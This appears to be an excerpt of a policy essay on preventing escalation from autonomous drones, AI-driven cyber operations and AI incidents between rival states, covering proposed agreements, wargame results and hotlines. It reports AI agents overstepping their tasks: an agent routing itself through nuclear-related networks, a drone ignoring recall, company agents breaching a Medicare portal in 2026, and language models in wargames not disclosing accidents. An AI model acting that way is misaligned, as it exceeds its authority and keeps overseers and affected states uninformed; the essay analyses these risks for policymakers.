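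Officers also have to recognise a hostile manoeuvre. When a crewed aircraft turns towards a ship, sailors can often tell from the aircraft's type, weapons and usual behaviour whether the crew is curious or starting an attack run. This is harder with small drones, because loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive on a target, look much like surveillance drones. The 1972 agreement tells pilots to use "the greatest caution and prudence" and leaves them to judge what that means, but software needs numerical limits, such as a minimum distance, a top speed near ships or a ban on pointing the nose at a ship for more than a few seconds. The secret safe distance in Syria was one such limit.

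None of these agreements settles whether shooting down a drone counts as an attack in the same way as killing a crew. Governments have so far treated it as less serious. The United States protested about the MQ-9 but did not use force. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off strikes because they might have killed 150 people, which would have been disproportionate. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it five days later.

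CNAS suggests that uncrewed vehicles can serve as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, letting a state show resolve without killing anyone. But officers may attack drones more readily if they expect no response, and some drones are not expendable. If a state depends on one to watch for an attack, shooting it down could frighten that state much as losing a radar would.

### When two automated systems react to each other

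Suppose A has programmed its patrol drone to stay at least two kilometres from other aircraft, and B has programmed its own to follow intruders from one kilometre. Both rules look cautious, but when the drones meet, following them makes B's drone keep closing in and A's keep backing away. If B's drone comes from the sea, A's retreats towards B's coast. At 180 kilometres an hour, it will be 30 kilometres nearer the radar in ten minutes.

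*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for CNAS, describes a similar problem in financial markets, where trading programs, sometimes quite simple ones, have interacted in unexpected ways. It also notes that commanders may be unable to recall a drone without a communications link, even after their leaders have agreed to stop fighting.

One suggestion is a "shoot-second" posture, in which an autonomous vehicle never fires unless someone fires at it. If every state adopted it, and every vehicle detected attacks without error, no vehicle would fire first. But sensors can be wrong. Suppose armed drones from two rival states meet in pairs 20 times a day, and each drone wrongly registers an attack once in 10,000 encounters. That makes 7,300 encounters a year with two chances of error in each, or about 1.5 accidental exchanges of fire a year. The chance of at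 least one is 77%. These figures are invented, but they show how even a low error rate can lead to accidental fighting when drones meet often.

A shoot-second rule is riskier still around crewed aircraft. In July 2023 a Russian fighter over Syria dropped flares that damaged the propeller of an MQ-9 drone, whose operators did not shoot back. An autonomous drone following that rule might have fired back and could have killed the Russian pilot. A and B would do better to have their drones leave the area when they detect an attack, and let a person decide what to do next.

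### The proposed agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre's International Autonomous Incidents Agreement would update the 1972 rules, mainly for the air and the sea. States would write down how their autonomous vehicles behave near other forces, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and set up a channel, perhaps a hotline, for questions. The agreement would not have to be legally binding. Horowitz and Scharre offer the idea for discussion and do not press states to adopt it. Lauren Kahn makes a stronger case in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, arguing that clashes between such systems are inevitable and that states should agree beforehand on how to handle them.

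Prize law, which governed how warships and privateers treated other vessels in wartime, is a historical model for rules on autonomous vehicles. Captains were out of touch with their governments for months, so states gave them rules about whom they could attack and how to treat the crews. A drone without a communications link is in a similar position. The best rules would be ones that a state hurts itself by breaking. The ban on killing soldiers who surrender is an example, since an army that breaks it will face enemies who fight to the death.

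Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, and closing some areas to autonomous vehicles. These areas could include demilitarised zones, airliner routes and waters that two states both claim. Governments might refuse to close disputed waters because staying away could look like giving up their claim. A and B would find it easier to agree on a circle around the radar, because nobody disputes who owns the radar.

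Kahn (2022), in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, also proposes a promise to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed aircraft and submarines. A rival that believed the promise would have less reason to fear that a stray drone was carrying a nuclear weapon. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-capable underwater drone, is an obstacle to such a promise.

### Objections and replies

Marking a drone as autonomous may invite attacks on it, because an enemy can see from the mark that nobody is aboard and perhaps that nobody is watching. CNAS warns that a rival might also provoke a drone on purpose to learn how its software reacts. States could partly address these risks by using the marks only in peacetime and switching them off if fighting began. But a drone may also switch from remote control to autonomy in mid-flight, so a painted stripe cannot show which mode it is in. "Levels of autonomy" are also hard to define,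 and operators have sometimes misunderstood their own systems. B's officers would have a better idea of what to do if a light or radio signal showed that a drone had lost contact and was returning home. CNAS likewise recommends a way for vehicles to show that their operators have lost control.

Software can also change after a state has made its promise. An update meant to improve navigation might shorten the distance a drone keeps from ships. Horowitz and Scharre argue that the agreement should therefore govern behaviour, which other states can see, and not the code. The state then has to test every update against its promises. This approach works well for daily conduct but badly for rare events, because B would learn how A's drone reacts under fire only when somebody fired at it.

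The same limit applies to verification, the objection that critics of any such agreement are likely to raise first. CNAS sorts possible rules by whether the other side could check them:

| Promise | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|
| Stay out of an agreed area | Yes, for vehicles it can detect |
| Keep a set distance, speed or altitude | Yes |
| Carry certain lights or broadcast a position | Yes |
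| Carry no weapons | Sometimes, by looking |
| Stay under remote control | No |
| Fire only when attacked | No, until it happens |
| Send no more than a set number | Not reliably, since small drones are easy to hide |
| Carry no nuclear weapons | No |

An agreement made only of checkable promises would still be worth having, though it would not cover people's biggest worry, which is when the machine will shoot. Some of its rules would also be impractical for secret missions, because a spy drone that broadcasts its position is useless. Submarines in the First World War had a similar problem, since they could not obey prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves. States will probably accept such rules for patrols and break them for secret missions.

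Rules would not restrain a pilot who intends to cause an incident. CNAS concludes that such rules probably would not have saved the MQ-9 in 2023. But they could make a deliberate act easier to recognise, because a pilot who breaks a clear rule can't plausibly blame confusion.

### What states have done so far

By December 2026 no state was publicly known to have joined or formally proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents. OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports the nearest development, a framework accepted in Geneva. It deals with regulating the weapons themselves, not with what two rivals' drones should do when they meet. There has been some interest in China, where Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the army, called in February 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited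 the 1972 agreement as an example.

A state can announce rules for its own uncrewed vehicles before its rival agrees to any. CNAS recommends that the United States and its allies first declare how their uncrewed vehicles will behave, then amend the existing rules with China, and only then negotiate a fuller agreement. Breaking Defense reports that experts in a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the declaration would be worthwhile even if China refused to join or broke its word. A wargame can't establish how China would respond. But if one state publishes the distance its drones will keep and a number to call when one strays, its rival's crews can use both immediately, even without an agreement.

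## Warning about cyber operations

Cyber operations are the hardest kind to warn about. B's crews can watch a drone and measure how far it stays from the radar, but they can't watch an AI agent moving through the network between the radar and headquarters. If A announced that an agent was coming, they could lock it out.

### Why advance notice ruins the operation

A warning can stop a cyber intrusion, though it would not stop a missile from flying. An intrusion usually depends on a stolen password or a flaw in the target's software, and a warned target can change the password, repair the flaw or unplug the machine. Suppose A wants to shut down the software that schedules B's supply trucks, so that no spare parts reach the drone depot for a night. If A announces this at noon, B's technicians can disconnect the software by one o'clock and work from paper lists. They will also look for A's way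 in, and if they close it, A may lose other operations that used the same flaw.

The right time for A to send such a notice is also unclear. Acton (2020) points out in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that intruders often plant malware (hostile software) in peacetime and leave it dormant for a later crisis. A could announce the break-in months before using the malware, or wait until it activates the malware. Either way, B would search its networks at once.

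A notice that names the network is therefore almost certain to ruin the operation, so A must choose between operating secretly and not operating at all. If a misreading would do A 2,000 times as much harm as the operation would do it good, as in the depot raid, the secret operation makes sense only if the chance that B both finds and misreads it is below 0.05%. If B has a 5% chance of finding the operation and a 10% chance of then misreading it, the combined risk is 0.5%, ten times too high. These figures are invented. A could argue that a misreading would do much less harm in the case of the truck software, but it could hardly argue that about malware in B's early-warning network.

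Attackers have good reasons to interfere with a radar just before a strike. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) lists an operation that neutralised Syrian radars and helped Israeli aircraft bomb a suspected nuclear reactor in 2007. Malware can also leave the screens looking normal. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. If B's officers find malware in the early-warning network, they can no longer trust their screens to show whether missiles are on the way.

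### How an intrusion can look like a nuclear threat

James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, describes three ways a cyber operation could lead a state to believe, wrongly, that a rival was threatening its nuclear forces. In each case, the state that carried out the operation may consider it fairly harmless.

One danger is that the victim mistakes spying for an attack. Suppose A fears that B is preparing its nuclear weapons and puts a spying program into B's missile command network to check. If B's technicians discover the program, they may need days to work out what it can do, and B's leaders may have to decide how to respond before then. Even if the technicians quickly prove that the program can only copy files, A could send a destructive one through the same security hole until they close it. Interface, a research institute in Berlin, adds that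 an intruder's goal can change from spying to disruption during an operation.

B would have reason to worry even if it were sure that A was only spying, because the copied files might show where B's mobile launchers are. States also use satellites to look for launchers, but the target seldom learns whether its camouflage has worked. Acton argues that when a state finds an intruder in its network, it knows that some of its defences have failed and may fear that an attack is close.

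Malware can also spread further than its makers intended. Stuxnet got into Natanz although the plant's control computers had no internet connection, and it later spread to computers in many other countries. Similarly, malware aimed only at conventional military networks could infect nuclear ones. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either kind of weapon, and the networks that command them are a likely route for such an infection. Planners find it much harder to predict where malware will go than to estimate how often a bomb will miss, because they can't test malware on the real target without revealing it, and a simulation is only as accurate as their intelligence about the network. No public case shows malware reaching a nuclear command network by accident.

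Finally, the victim may blame the wrong state. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that somebody had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so this mistake carried little nuclear risk. But China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks. If Washington found an intrusion during a crisis with one of them, another could be responsible.

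Acton also describes how a false alarm can arise without an intrusion. A state that believes its rival is very good at hiding cyberattacks may suspect one whenever a computer fails, and operators may prefer that explanation if they would otherwise be blamed. State A can't prevent such false alarms by holding back its own operations, but it can answer when State B asks about a failure.

Experts disagree about how vulnerable nuclear command networks are. Acton quotes three Russian specialists, one of them a former general in the missile forces, who thought Russia's isolated systems were probably safe from cyberattack. Another Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks most nuclear-armed states can penetrate these networks to some degree, but stresses how hard it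 is to do this remotely and stay hidden. Acton's argument depends more on the victim's fear of an attack than on the attacker's actual capabilities.

### Evidence that cyber operations rarely escalate

Acton's mechanisms are plausible, but the record of real cyber operations is more reassuring. Jacquelyn Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) reviews studies of wartime hacking, wargames, surveys and large sets of cyber incidents. These studies found that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises, and that they sometimes calm a crisis by giving leaders another way to respond. This may be because most cyber operations do little lasting physical damage and people react to them less emotionally than to bombs. But almost all of the operations in this record were against targets other than nuclear command systems, and there is no collection of attacks on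 those systems to study.

Schneider and two colleagues at the Naval War College therefore ran a wargame, which they describe in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). They divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equal neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour could use the same weapon against them.

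| Team had the cyber weapon | Neighbour had it | Teams that raised their nuclear alert, first crisis | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 41% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 28% | 0% |
| No | No | 28% | 0% |

Many players on the vulnerable teams said the weakness made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted that their own would work. This is evidence against the idea that fear of a cyberattack pushes leaders to strike first. The teams that had the cyber weapon were bolder, and often planned to combine it with air strikes or raids on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the gap between 21% and 11% means little, but all of those teams had the cyber weapon.

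Vulnerability did lead some teams to take a worrying step: they gave launch authority to lower commanders or automated the launch, so that a cyberattack could not cut the leaders off from their weapons. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell the neighbour about the order. A spy who entered that network without knowing about the order would risk provoking a nuclear strike.

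The game does not really test Acton's mechanisms. The teams read about their vulnerability in a briefing before they made their plans, so nobody had to guess the purpose of malware found during a crisis. No opponent reacted to their moves. The cyber weapon was also stronger than anything Acton expects. He thinks a real attack could at best delay a launch, because nuclear states keep more than one way to send the order. The designers exaggerated the weapon's power on purpose, reasoning that if even this weapon changed nothing, weaker ones wouldn't either.

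The results are more informative about the sender than about the receiver. Among teams that had the cyber weapon in the second crisis, 82% used it when only they had it, and 92% used it when their neighbour had it too. Over 30% of the teams without the weapon included it in their plans anyway. Many players thought it less escalatory than other options because it was covert. A's planners will probably make the same mistake and underestimate how badly B could react to discovering an intrusion.

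In her 2026 article, Schneider argues that the danger depends on how a state has built its networks. If B has many sensors with many links between them, losing one hardly matters. But states increasingly send the data from all their sensors to a few central hubs. Like the American early-warning satellites, these hubs serve both conventional and nuclear forces. She considers planting false data the most dangerous attack, because officers who discover some of it may stop believing anything the system shows. Any promise that A makes about B's radar should therefore cover the hubs too.

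### What AI agents change

AI agents can now find software flaws and break into networks with little or no human help, which gives both sides less time to react. Tianjiao Jiang, a Fudan University scholar whose proposals The Straits Times reported in September 2026, describes how one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity. The other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anybody understood what had happened.

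Agents also let a state run many more operations, which raises the chance that one of them goes wrong. Suppose each operation against an ordinary military network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up in a nuclear-related system by mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 2% with 20 operations and 86% with 2,000. The error rate and the numbers of operations are invented, but they show why a rate that was tolerable for human hackers may be too high for agents.

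The agent's own choices could cause such a mistake. If A tells it to reach the truck software, the easiest route may run through a headquarters server that also carries early-warning data. Interface warns operators against using AI-written code that nobody has properly reviewed, and against releasing self-copying malware without a reliable way to stop it. But an agent might recognise that it had entered a nuclear network and withdraw, which an ordinary self-copying program can't do. A could rely on this only after testing it, and A has no copy of B's network to test it on.

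B will also have more suspects, since a small group with a capable AI agent can attempt what once took a skilled team. AI may help B's technicians work out in minutes what a piece of malware does. It will help them less in identifying the sender, because an attacker can use someone else's tools and route the attack through computers in other countries.

Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, doubts that any of this by itself changes the threshold for nuclear use. She concludes that states will respond to the target, the damage and the casualties, whether or not the attacker used AI. Much of the evidence comes from an expert workshop and scenarios, so it is informed judgement rather than a test. Her conclusion also offers little reassurance about Acton's cases, because in them the victim is wrong about the target or the purpose. Kunertova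 adds that complex AI systems fail in ways that are hard to tell from foreign interference, which would make false alarms of the kind Acton describes more common.

### Alternatives to advance notice

A can still reassure B without announcing its operations in advance.

| Alternative | What it helps to prevent | What it costs A |
|---|---|---|
| A standing promise to stay out of nuclear command networks | Alarm over spying in those networks | Intelligence about B's nuclear forces |
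| Human approval for any operation near them | An agent entering them on its own initiative | Time, and leaders' attention |
| A general notice that names no targets | B reading widespread failures as the start of a nuclear attack | B strengthens every network and may blame A for unrelated faults |
| A message at the moment of effect | B misreading an attack it can already see | The chance to deny responsibility |
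| A prompt answer when asked | Blame for another state's malware or an ordinary fault | Secrecy about A's own operations |

Acton suggests that states could agree not to launch cyber operations of any kind against each other's nuclear forces and command systems. He argues that such a promise might hold even though nobody could verify it by inspection, because each side would constantly scan its own networks, and a state that broke the promise would risk discovery and a response in kind. In 2015, President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither country would steal business secrets through hacking to help its own companies. Three years later, a US counterintelligence agency judged that Chinese hacking had fallen and was aimed mostly at defence contractors and at technology and communications firms. That is modest evidence that an unverifiable promise can change behaviour, though giving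 up commercial theft is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up cyber espionage against a rival's nuclear forces.

A has to specify which networks its promise covers, and B won't provide a list of its nuclear networks because the list would help A attack them. A could instead describe them by function, as the sensors that detect missiles, the hubs that process the sensor data and the links that carry launch orders. Some of these also serve conventional forces, so A would be giving up conventional military targets too. A would also lose a source of intelligence that might reassure it in a crisis that B's missiles were not on alert. Satellites and intercepted radio traffic could replace only part of that intelligence.

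Human approval is easier to arrange because A can do it alone. Acton wants the head of government to decide on any operation that would directly affect another state's nuclear systems, and wants planners to offer at least one option that leaves those systems alone. He also wants people outside the hacking unit to judge how the rival would react, since the unit's staff seldom have that training. If an AI agent carries out the campaign, approving the campaign as a whole is not enough. The agent also has to stop and ask before it enters any network that might be part of a nuclear system, even if it loses access while it waits. These approvals still won't stop malware that spreads unnoticed.

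The general notice is the weakest of the five. A could write, "We will act against your military supply networks this week, and we will not enter your nuclear command systems." B could not check this the way its radar crews can check a drone notice against the tracks on their screens. B's technicians would search everywhere, and if they found another state's malware, they would probably attribute it to A. Such a notice makes sense mainly in an open war, when B expects cyberattacks anyway and needs to know which systems A will not attack.

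If B is bound to notice an attack, a message sent as it takes effect works much better. A can write the text beforehand and send it as the truck software stops: "We caused this failure. It will end at 06:00 UTC. We have not entered your early-warning network." The message comes too late to spoil the attack. A has to check the agent's records before sending the last sentence, since B may find evidence that it is false. The method is useless for spying, which succeeds only if B notices nothing.

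A prompt answer matters most when B finds malware and doesn't know whose it is. B might ask whether a program in its early-warning network belongs to A. If A is spying there, it has to admit it, lie or refuse to answer, and a refusal will sound like an admission. If A has kept its promise to stay out, it can truthfully say no. But a liar would also say no, so A should add something B can check, such as technical details that help B's technicians find the rest of the malware. Someone in A's government also has to know about every agency's operations, or an honest answer may take days.

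A's best combination is the standing promise, human approval and an office that can answer such questions at any hour. If B will notice an attack, A can also send a message as the attack takes effect.

### The link of 2013 and the message of 2016

In a joint statement in June 2013, the presidents of the United States and Russia set up three channels for communicating about cyber threats and incidents (White House, 2013). The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about threats. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already carried missile notices, could also carry urgent messages about cyber incidents. Senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin would have a direct line.

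Arms Control Law's *Call Me, Maybe* (2013) quotes the official description of the messages between the centres, which includes "formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents of national concern". Such an inquiry is close to what B needs when it finds strange malware, but neither side promised to announce its own operations.

A joint working group first met in Washington that November, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. Its parent commission stopped work after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but the links survived. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications Nuclear States* (2022) still lists a cyber hotline between the two countries.

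The best-known use of the arrangement came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. Hackers had been probing state election systems, and the United States wrote to Moscow over the link between the centres. Voice of America cites a Washington Post columnist who said the message followed a template for crisis communication. In the part quoted by NBC Philadelphia, the United States said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace, and added, "We will hold Russia to those standards." According to The Independent, officials said the Obama administration had never used the cyber channel before.

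*Now the Spooks Are Leaking Criticism of Obama’s Sole Use* (emptywheel, 2016) recounts that an official told NBC the message was muddled and Russia's reply non-committal. The criticism is fair if the quoted sentences are typical, because they don't specify which acts would bring which response. No evidence has emerged that Russia changed votes on election day, but it may never have planned to. The episode is also limited evidence about warning a rival of one's own operation, because here the possible victim was warning the suspected attacker. It does show that a link built for missile notices can carry a message about hacking, and that the recipient may give no useful answer.

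Two wider arrangements help officials find the right person to ask. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which includes the United States and Russia but not China, adopted voluntary measures on cyber incidents in 2013 and added more in 2016. Under them, states name contact points and can ask for consultations when an incident might cause political or military tension. In 2024 the United Nations opened a worldwide directory in which governments can list diplomatic and technical contacts. B could use it to find A's office, but neither arrangement obliges A to announce or admit an operation.

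### The proposals of September 2026

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang published their proposals together in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times, neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

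Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines that would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. The red lines would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they don't use the term for different degrees of autonomy. He also proposes a military hotline on which one side could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

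As reported, Sisson's rule covers attacks but not spying. An AI agent could therefore enter B's early-warning network on its own, copy files and leave without breaking the rule. B's technicians would see an intruder but could not tell that it was only spying, so they would be as alarmed as by an attack. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover every entry into a nuclear command network, whatever its purpose.

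B also can't check whether A follows the rule, because A could claim that the agent entered the network on its own. Acton's promise to stay out altogether is easier to check, because B would only have to find the agent and identify it as A's to show a breach. But it would be harder to agree on, because the United States and China would have to give up operations that their leaders might want to order. Schneider and colleagues expect any rule of restraint to be difficult, because their players used the cyber weapon so eagerly.

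Without Jiang's shared definition, A could claim that a human started an attack on B's command network when an officer had only told an agent to "disable B's air defences" and the agent chose that network itself. A useful definition would require a person to approve each network before the agent enters it. It should also specify whether an automatic counterattack by defensive software needs approval, since Jiang's example of accidental escalation begins with an automatic response.

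Extending the protection to energy and finance will be harder. Interface lists hackers who broke into American energy and water systems, and says their only operational goal could be to cause disruption later. A government that keeps such access for a possible war would have to give it up, and its rival could never be certain that it had. A narrow rule about nuclear command is more realistic, because both sides have a strong interest in avoiding a mistake there.

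A gains from requiring human approval even if B can't check that it does, since the rule may stop A's own agent from starting a crisis that nobody in A's government wanted. A can adopt the rule without an agreement, but the hotline needs a willing partner, and China's refusal to take American calls in 2023 is a reason to doubt it would have one. The hotline also needs someone on the sending side who can quickly find out what the agent did. If A's duty officer can say only that the matter is under investigation, B still has to decide what to do about the malware in its early-warning network.

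## Reporting an AI system that acted outside its orders

Three weeks into the ceasefire, at 02:40, one of A's unarmed patrol drones leaves its route and flies straight towards B's radar, thirty kilometres away. The operator sends the recall command twice, but the drone doesn't turn back. A didn't plan this, so it has no surprise operation to conceal by keeping quiet. But its duty officer doesn't know whether the cause is a software fault, jamming or a hacker, and at 180 kilometres an hour the drone will reach the radar in ten minutes.

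### What Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971

The oldest rule for such a message came out of the first Soviet-American talks on limiting strategic weapons. Both delegations worried about accidental war and set up a working group on what the two governments should tell each other after a nuclear incident. The resulting Accident Measures Agreement took effect on 30 September 1971 and has no end date. The U.S. Department of State publishes the text as *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971).

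Each side must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. The two sides must also notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if somebody seems to be interfering with those systems or their communications, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline.

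The word "unexplained" matters most for AI because it means a government must report an incident before it knows the cause. Other parts of the agreement fit AI incidents badly. The first duty would not apply to A's drone, which carries no nuclear weapon. The second would apply mostly to B, whose crews would see the unidentified object or the jamming. For other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side promises only to act in a way that reduces the chance of misinterpretation, and it "may" inform the other. A rule for AI incidents should oblige A to speak first, since only A knows that it gave no order.

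### India's two days of silence in 2022

India and Pakistan had a working hotline when an Indian missile went astray, but India didn't use it. At 6:43 p.m. on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air-defence centre detected a fast object inside India that then turned towards Pakistan, according to the Pakistani military statement in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). The object, a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, flew 124 kilometres over Pakistan in a little under four minutes, according to The Express Tribune's *BrahMos misadventure*. It damaged some houses near the city of Mian Channu and killed nobody.

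No message could have done much good in four minutes, but India could have contacted Pakistan afterwards. Indian air force officers rightly shut down their missile systems to prevent another launch, but nobody called Pakistan, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). Having heard nothing, Pakistan made the incident public the next day. India took 48 hours to confirm the misfire, as Kimball (2022) notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*.

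Bloomberg's sources also said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. Neither government answered Bloomberg's questions, so this may be exaggerated. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that an Indian government lawyer later told a court the misfire could have led to war. He was defending an officer's dismissal, though, so he had a reason to make the mistake sound grave.

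If Bloomberg's sources are right, Pakistan worked out for itself that the missile launch was probably a mistake. That was fairly easy to do with one unarmed missile in a calm month, but it would be much harder with a drone flying at an early-warning radar three weeks after a war.

India's explanation also changed. Its first statement blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. CASSTT, a Pakistani think tank, points out that the government later called it human error. In August 2022, India dismissed three officers. Pakistan had asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own. The Express Tribune's commentator was still weighing "deliberate design" as a possible explanation. India might have attracted less suspicion if it had reported the launch within minutes and said that it didn't yet know the cause.

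### The channel that Bessent and He proposed

The United States and China have published very little about how their planned channel for AI incidents will work. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The talks lasted 12 hours, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. American officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*.

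Bessent said the next day that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line" and would then discuss protocols. He gave uncontrollable AI agents and hackers who work for no government as examples of dangers the protocols might cover (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at the White House later that week. The American wording below is from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as Lonergan quotes it. The Chinese wording is from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

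| Point | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

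The two texts are otherwise almost identical. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry's English text keeps "AI". The difference could matter in practice because the navigation software in a patrol drone is AI by most definitions, but few people would call it superintelligent.

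On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), gave 27 November as the date of the next round. It is unclear what the two sides decided in that round, or whether anyone could use the channel in early December.

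### What the two governments have left open

The White House statement does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what the two sides would tell each other. "Serious" could mean that many people died, that software escaped its operators' control, or that the other country's warning crews might be alarmed. Only the last meaning would reliably cover A's drone, which has hurt nobody and may still turn back.

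It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems. The Chinese statement lists it among the summit's eight results and mentions the memorandum on military crisis communication separately, as an agreement between the armed forces. Trade officials are negotiating the channel, and United Daily News reports that they were preparing the November round within the trade talks. Bessent's examples are also mostly civilian. All this suggests that the channel is for accidents at AI companies. But the Americans first proposed it for national security incidents, which would surely include a military AI agent loose in a foreign network.

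If officers have to report a stray drone on the military line but a stray AI agent on the AI channel, an officer in a hurry may choose the wrong one. The offices that run the two channels should at least forward misdirected messages to each other without asking permission.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent wants prompt warnings, but neither country has published a time limit. Jiang's proposed military hotline is clearer on one point, since it would let a sender report before knowing the cause. Lonergan notes that the new arrangements include no enforcement or verification and treats them as confidence-building measures, which is fair. The channel could still be useful without inspectors, but it would be of little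 use unless an officer were on duty to receive alerts.

### How slowly the AI incidents of 2026 came out

Companies' AI agents have already broken into other people's systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

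These incidents are weak evidence about how an army would report a stray weapon to a rival, because they were civilian and Australia is an American ally without nuclear weapons. But they show that an AI incident can go unreported for months, while India stayed silent about a missile for two days. Part of the reason may be that an agent may leave only a few lines in an unread log, while a missile shows up on radar and leaves a crater.

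A delay like that can arise because the company notices late, which calls for better monitoring, or because it tells the government late, which calls for a legal deadline. A's government needs both measures, because it can't warn B about something a company hasn't reported. If B's technicians found an agent from one of A's companies in the early-warning network in June, they would be unlikely to wait until September to decide whose it was.

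### A reporting procedure for A

A state first has to decide which incidents to report. The test in the 1971 US-Soviet agreement is whether an incident could create a risk of nuclear war, which requires a duty officer to make a political judgement, possibly in the middle of the night. A list of places and networks where incidents must be reported is easier to apply.

| Threshold | Reports a year | Main drawback |
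|---|---|---|
| Every lost radio link | 600 | B stops reading them |
| Every crossing of the ceasefire line | 30 | Most are harmless |
| Any approach within 50 km of an early-warning site, or any entry into a nuclear-related network | 2 | Misses sites that A doesn't know about |
| Only incidents that cause damage | Fewer than 1 | The message comes after the alarm |

A should send B an urgent message when an incident meets the third threshold and report the other crossings in their daily exchange. People should decide whether an incident meets that threshold, since none of the language models in Payne's games told a rival about an accident.

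A has to send the first message before anyone knows the cause. Under the earlier assumptions, a written notice took 101 minutes to get from A's commander to B's radar crew. Without the hour for drafting and approval, it would still take 41 minutes, and the drone needs ten. So A's operations officer should phone B's operations officer at once, without asking permission, and send a written version afterwards. On the call, the officer should read out a text that A's leaders approved months ago, filling in the blanks left for details.

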